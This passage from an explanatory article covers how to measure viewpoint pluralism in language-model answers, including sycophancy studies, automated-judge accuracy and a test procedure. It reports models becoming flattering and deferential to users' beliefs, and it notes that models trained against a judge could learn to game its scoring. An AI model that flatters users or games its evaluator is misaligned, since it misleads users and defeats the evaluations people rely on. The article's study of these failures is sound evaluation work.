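| Remote work | 100% | 10% |
| Vegetarianism | 85% | 0% |
| Shape of the Earth | 0% | 100% |

The first two rows show sycophancy. The next two show a one-sided default, which is a different problem for pluralism. The last row shows a model that sticks to the facts. Each percentage comes from about 20 trials.

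More information about the user seems to increase the risk, but not in every way. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of real conversations between 38 people and GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding this history tended to make models more flattering, but it made them mirror a user's worldview more closely only when they could infer that worldview accurately. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgments and debates. Personal information generally made the models more validating and deferential, but whether they also adopted the user's beliefs depended on the context.

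A user profile can improve an answer's tone while reducing its coverage. A builder could ask the model to collect the viewpoints before it sees the profile, then use the profile only to choose the examples or the reading level. Answering without a profile avoids part of the problem, but the question can still reveal a belief, as in "Why is the council trying to kill our shops?" In that case, a builder could add a first step that rewrites the question neutrally. These studies tested neither safeguard, so a builder would need to measure whether each one works.

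The model should also distinguish a stated belief from a request. A resident who asks for the case against closure wants steerable pluralism, and the model should provide it. But mentioning that they own a shop isn't a request to hide the other side.

Pressure from a user can build up over several turns, so a test of first answers alone would miss its effects. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a system can be pluralistic across a population and still fail an individual user who keeps pushing back, and illustrates this with two leading models.

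### How far to trust an automated judge

Repeating OvertonBench's survey for every version of a model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict participants' ratings. Gemini received each participant's written view and their ratings of other models' answers to the same question, then predicted how they would rate a new answer.

On the political questions, the judge's predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging each person's other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so most of the judge's accuracy may come from knowing how generously each person rates. It probably won't be as accurate for a builder who has a new question and no ratings from anyone. The judge was about equally accurate for men and women and for different ethnic groups, and its accuracy differed only slightly between political parties.

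The paper's headline result is a rank correlation of 0.88 between the scores based on the judge and those based on people. This is the average of eight reruns, each of which replaced one model's human ratings with predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven. If all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores instead, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26.

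Much of this gap comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored 0.226 on people's ratings, seventh out of eight, but the judge gave it 0.329, the highest score. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68. The judge also moved GPT-4.1 from fifth place to last. Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose using the judge to narrow down candidates before a human study, keeping perhaps four to six. The judge's top four included three of the people's top four, compared with an average of two for a random selection. Its top six included five of the people's top six, compared with a random average of 4.5. The judge is useful for discarding weak candidates, but not for claiming that one model is slightly better than another.

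PLURALEVAL's judge has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether two texts express the same opinion. It agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 pairs. Most of its mistakes were counting two opinions as the same when they were on the same topic but made subtly different points. Mundada and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models, because the same judge scores them all. That is true only if these mistakes are equally likely for every model's answers. A model that writes long or vague answers would probably benefit more from them than one that makes precise points.

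PERSPECTRA, a dataset by Nie and colleagues, can reveal such errors because its builders know which opinions each text contains. GPT-4o expanded each of 762 opinions into five passages of about 100 words in the style of Reddit comments. Human checkers rated a sample of these passages 4.92 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original opinion. In one task, a model must count the opinions in a paragraph that mixes sentences from several of them. Models tended to count too many, so as judges they might treat two wordings of one view as separate viewpoints and reward repetition.

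Models also misread concessions. In "closing the centre would clean the air, but the shops wouldn't survive it", the first half grants a point to the other side. A judge that misses this could count the answer as supporting closure, even though the answer mentions the clean-air argument only to dismiss it.

### How the judge's instructions change what counts

Judges can also disagree because they are following different instructions. OvertonBench's original judge considers the whole answer, while Fu and colleagues' version needs only one matching viewpoint. Here are three imaginary answers for the three camps in the city, with invented ratings:

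| Answer | Ratings from the three camps | Coverage if the whole answer counts | Coverage if one matching viewpoint is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues only for full closure | 5, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One clear sentence for each camp | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 3/3 |
| A fair paragraph for each camp | 4, 4, 4 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

The judge scores the one-sided answer above the brief answer with a sentence for each camp under the original instructions, but scores the brief answer as high as the fuller one under the changed instructions. A model trained against the original judge might learn to favour one camp when it can't satisfy all three, and a model trained against the changed judge might learn to mention everyone briefly. A builder has to choose the instructions before comparing models and publish them with the scores.

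### Feeling represented and being informed

A resident can judge whether an answer includes their own view, but can't easily tell which other views are missing. Mundada and colleagues give this as a reason for not asking people to rate an answer's overall pluralism, since a rater would first need to know all the viewpoints in the crowd. For example, an opponent of closure might give full marks to an answer that never mentions exemptions for disabled drivers.

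Feeling represented can conflict with being informed. Residents who wrongly believe that traffic deaths rose during the trial closure may rate an answer more highly if it repeats their belief without correcting it. Someone who holds a fringe view may welcome false balance, which *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists as a biased writing technique. The list also includes vague attributions such as "critics say" and presenting one side's view as widely accepted without evidence. Overton answers use many phrases like "some residents argue", which is another reason to give counts or name the groups.

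Perceived neutrality is also separate from coverage, since a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most of what people think. An earlier study had measured how politically slanted people found the answers of seven of the models in OvertonBench. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason to measure the two separately.

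None of these tests measures what readers know or believe after reading an answer, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effect on trust to future work. A proper experiment would randomly give readers a single recommendation, an Overton answer, or an Overton answer that also states what share of people hold each view. Readers would then describe a position they disagree with, estimate how many people hold it, and answer a factual question about the topic. People who hold that position could judge whether the description was fair.

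Such an experiment would need nearly 400 readers for each version of the answer to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of readers who can describe the opposing view. It should also record how many people stopped reading, because someone who closes a long answer after the first paragraph may learn nothing from it, even if its coverage is perfect.

### A short test procedure

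A builder can combine these methods as follows:

1. Choose the reference population and a mix of political and everyday questions. Collect written views from people who had no part in building the system, and ask them to vote on each other's statements.
2. Group the views, merge duplicates and record how many people hold each one. Set a minimum group size, but keep rarer views on a separate list so that they don't count as invented.
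3. Generate answers with the new system and with a plain instruction to reflect diverse values, at similar lengths. For both, report weighted and unweighted coverage, validity, and the coverage that a second sample of people achieves.
4. Have people check at least 100 of the automated judge's decisions, including some concessions and unfamiliar views. With 100 decisions and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Check separately for each system that the judge doesn't overrate it.
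5. Ask every question again with the user stating each of the main positions in turn, then again after the user objects to the first answer. Report the largest fall in coverage, and which views disappeared.
6. Show the finalists' answers to people from every group, including the smallest ones that the sample can support. Ask them whether the answer represents their view, and test what they have learned about the views they don't share.
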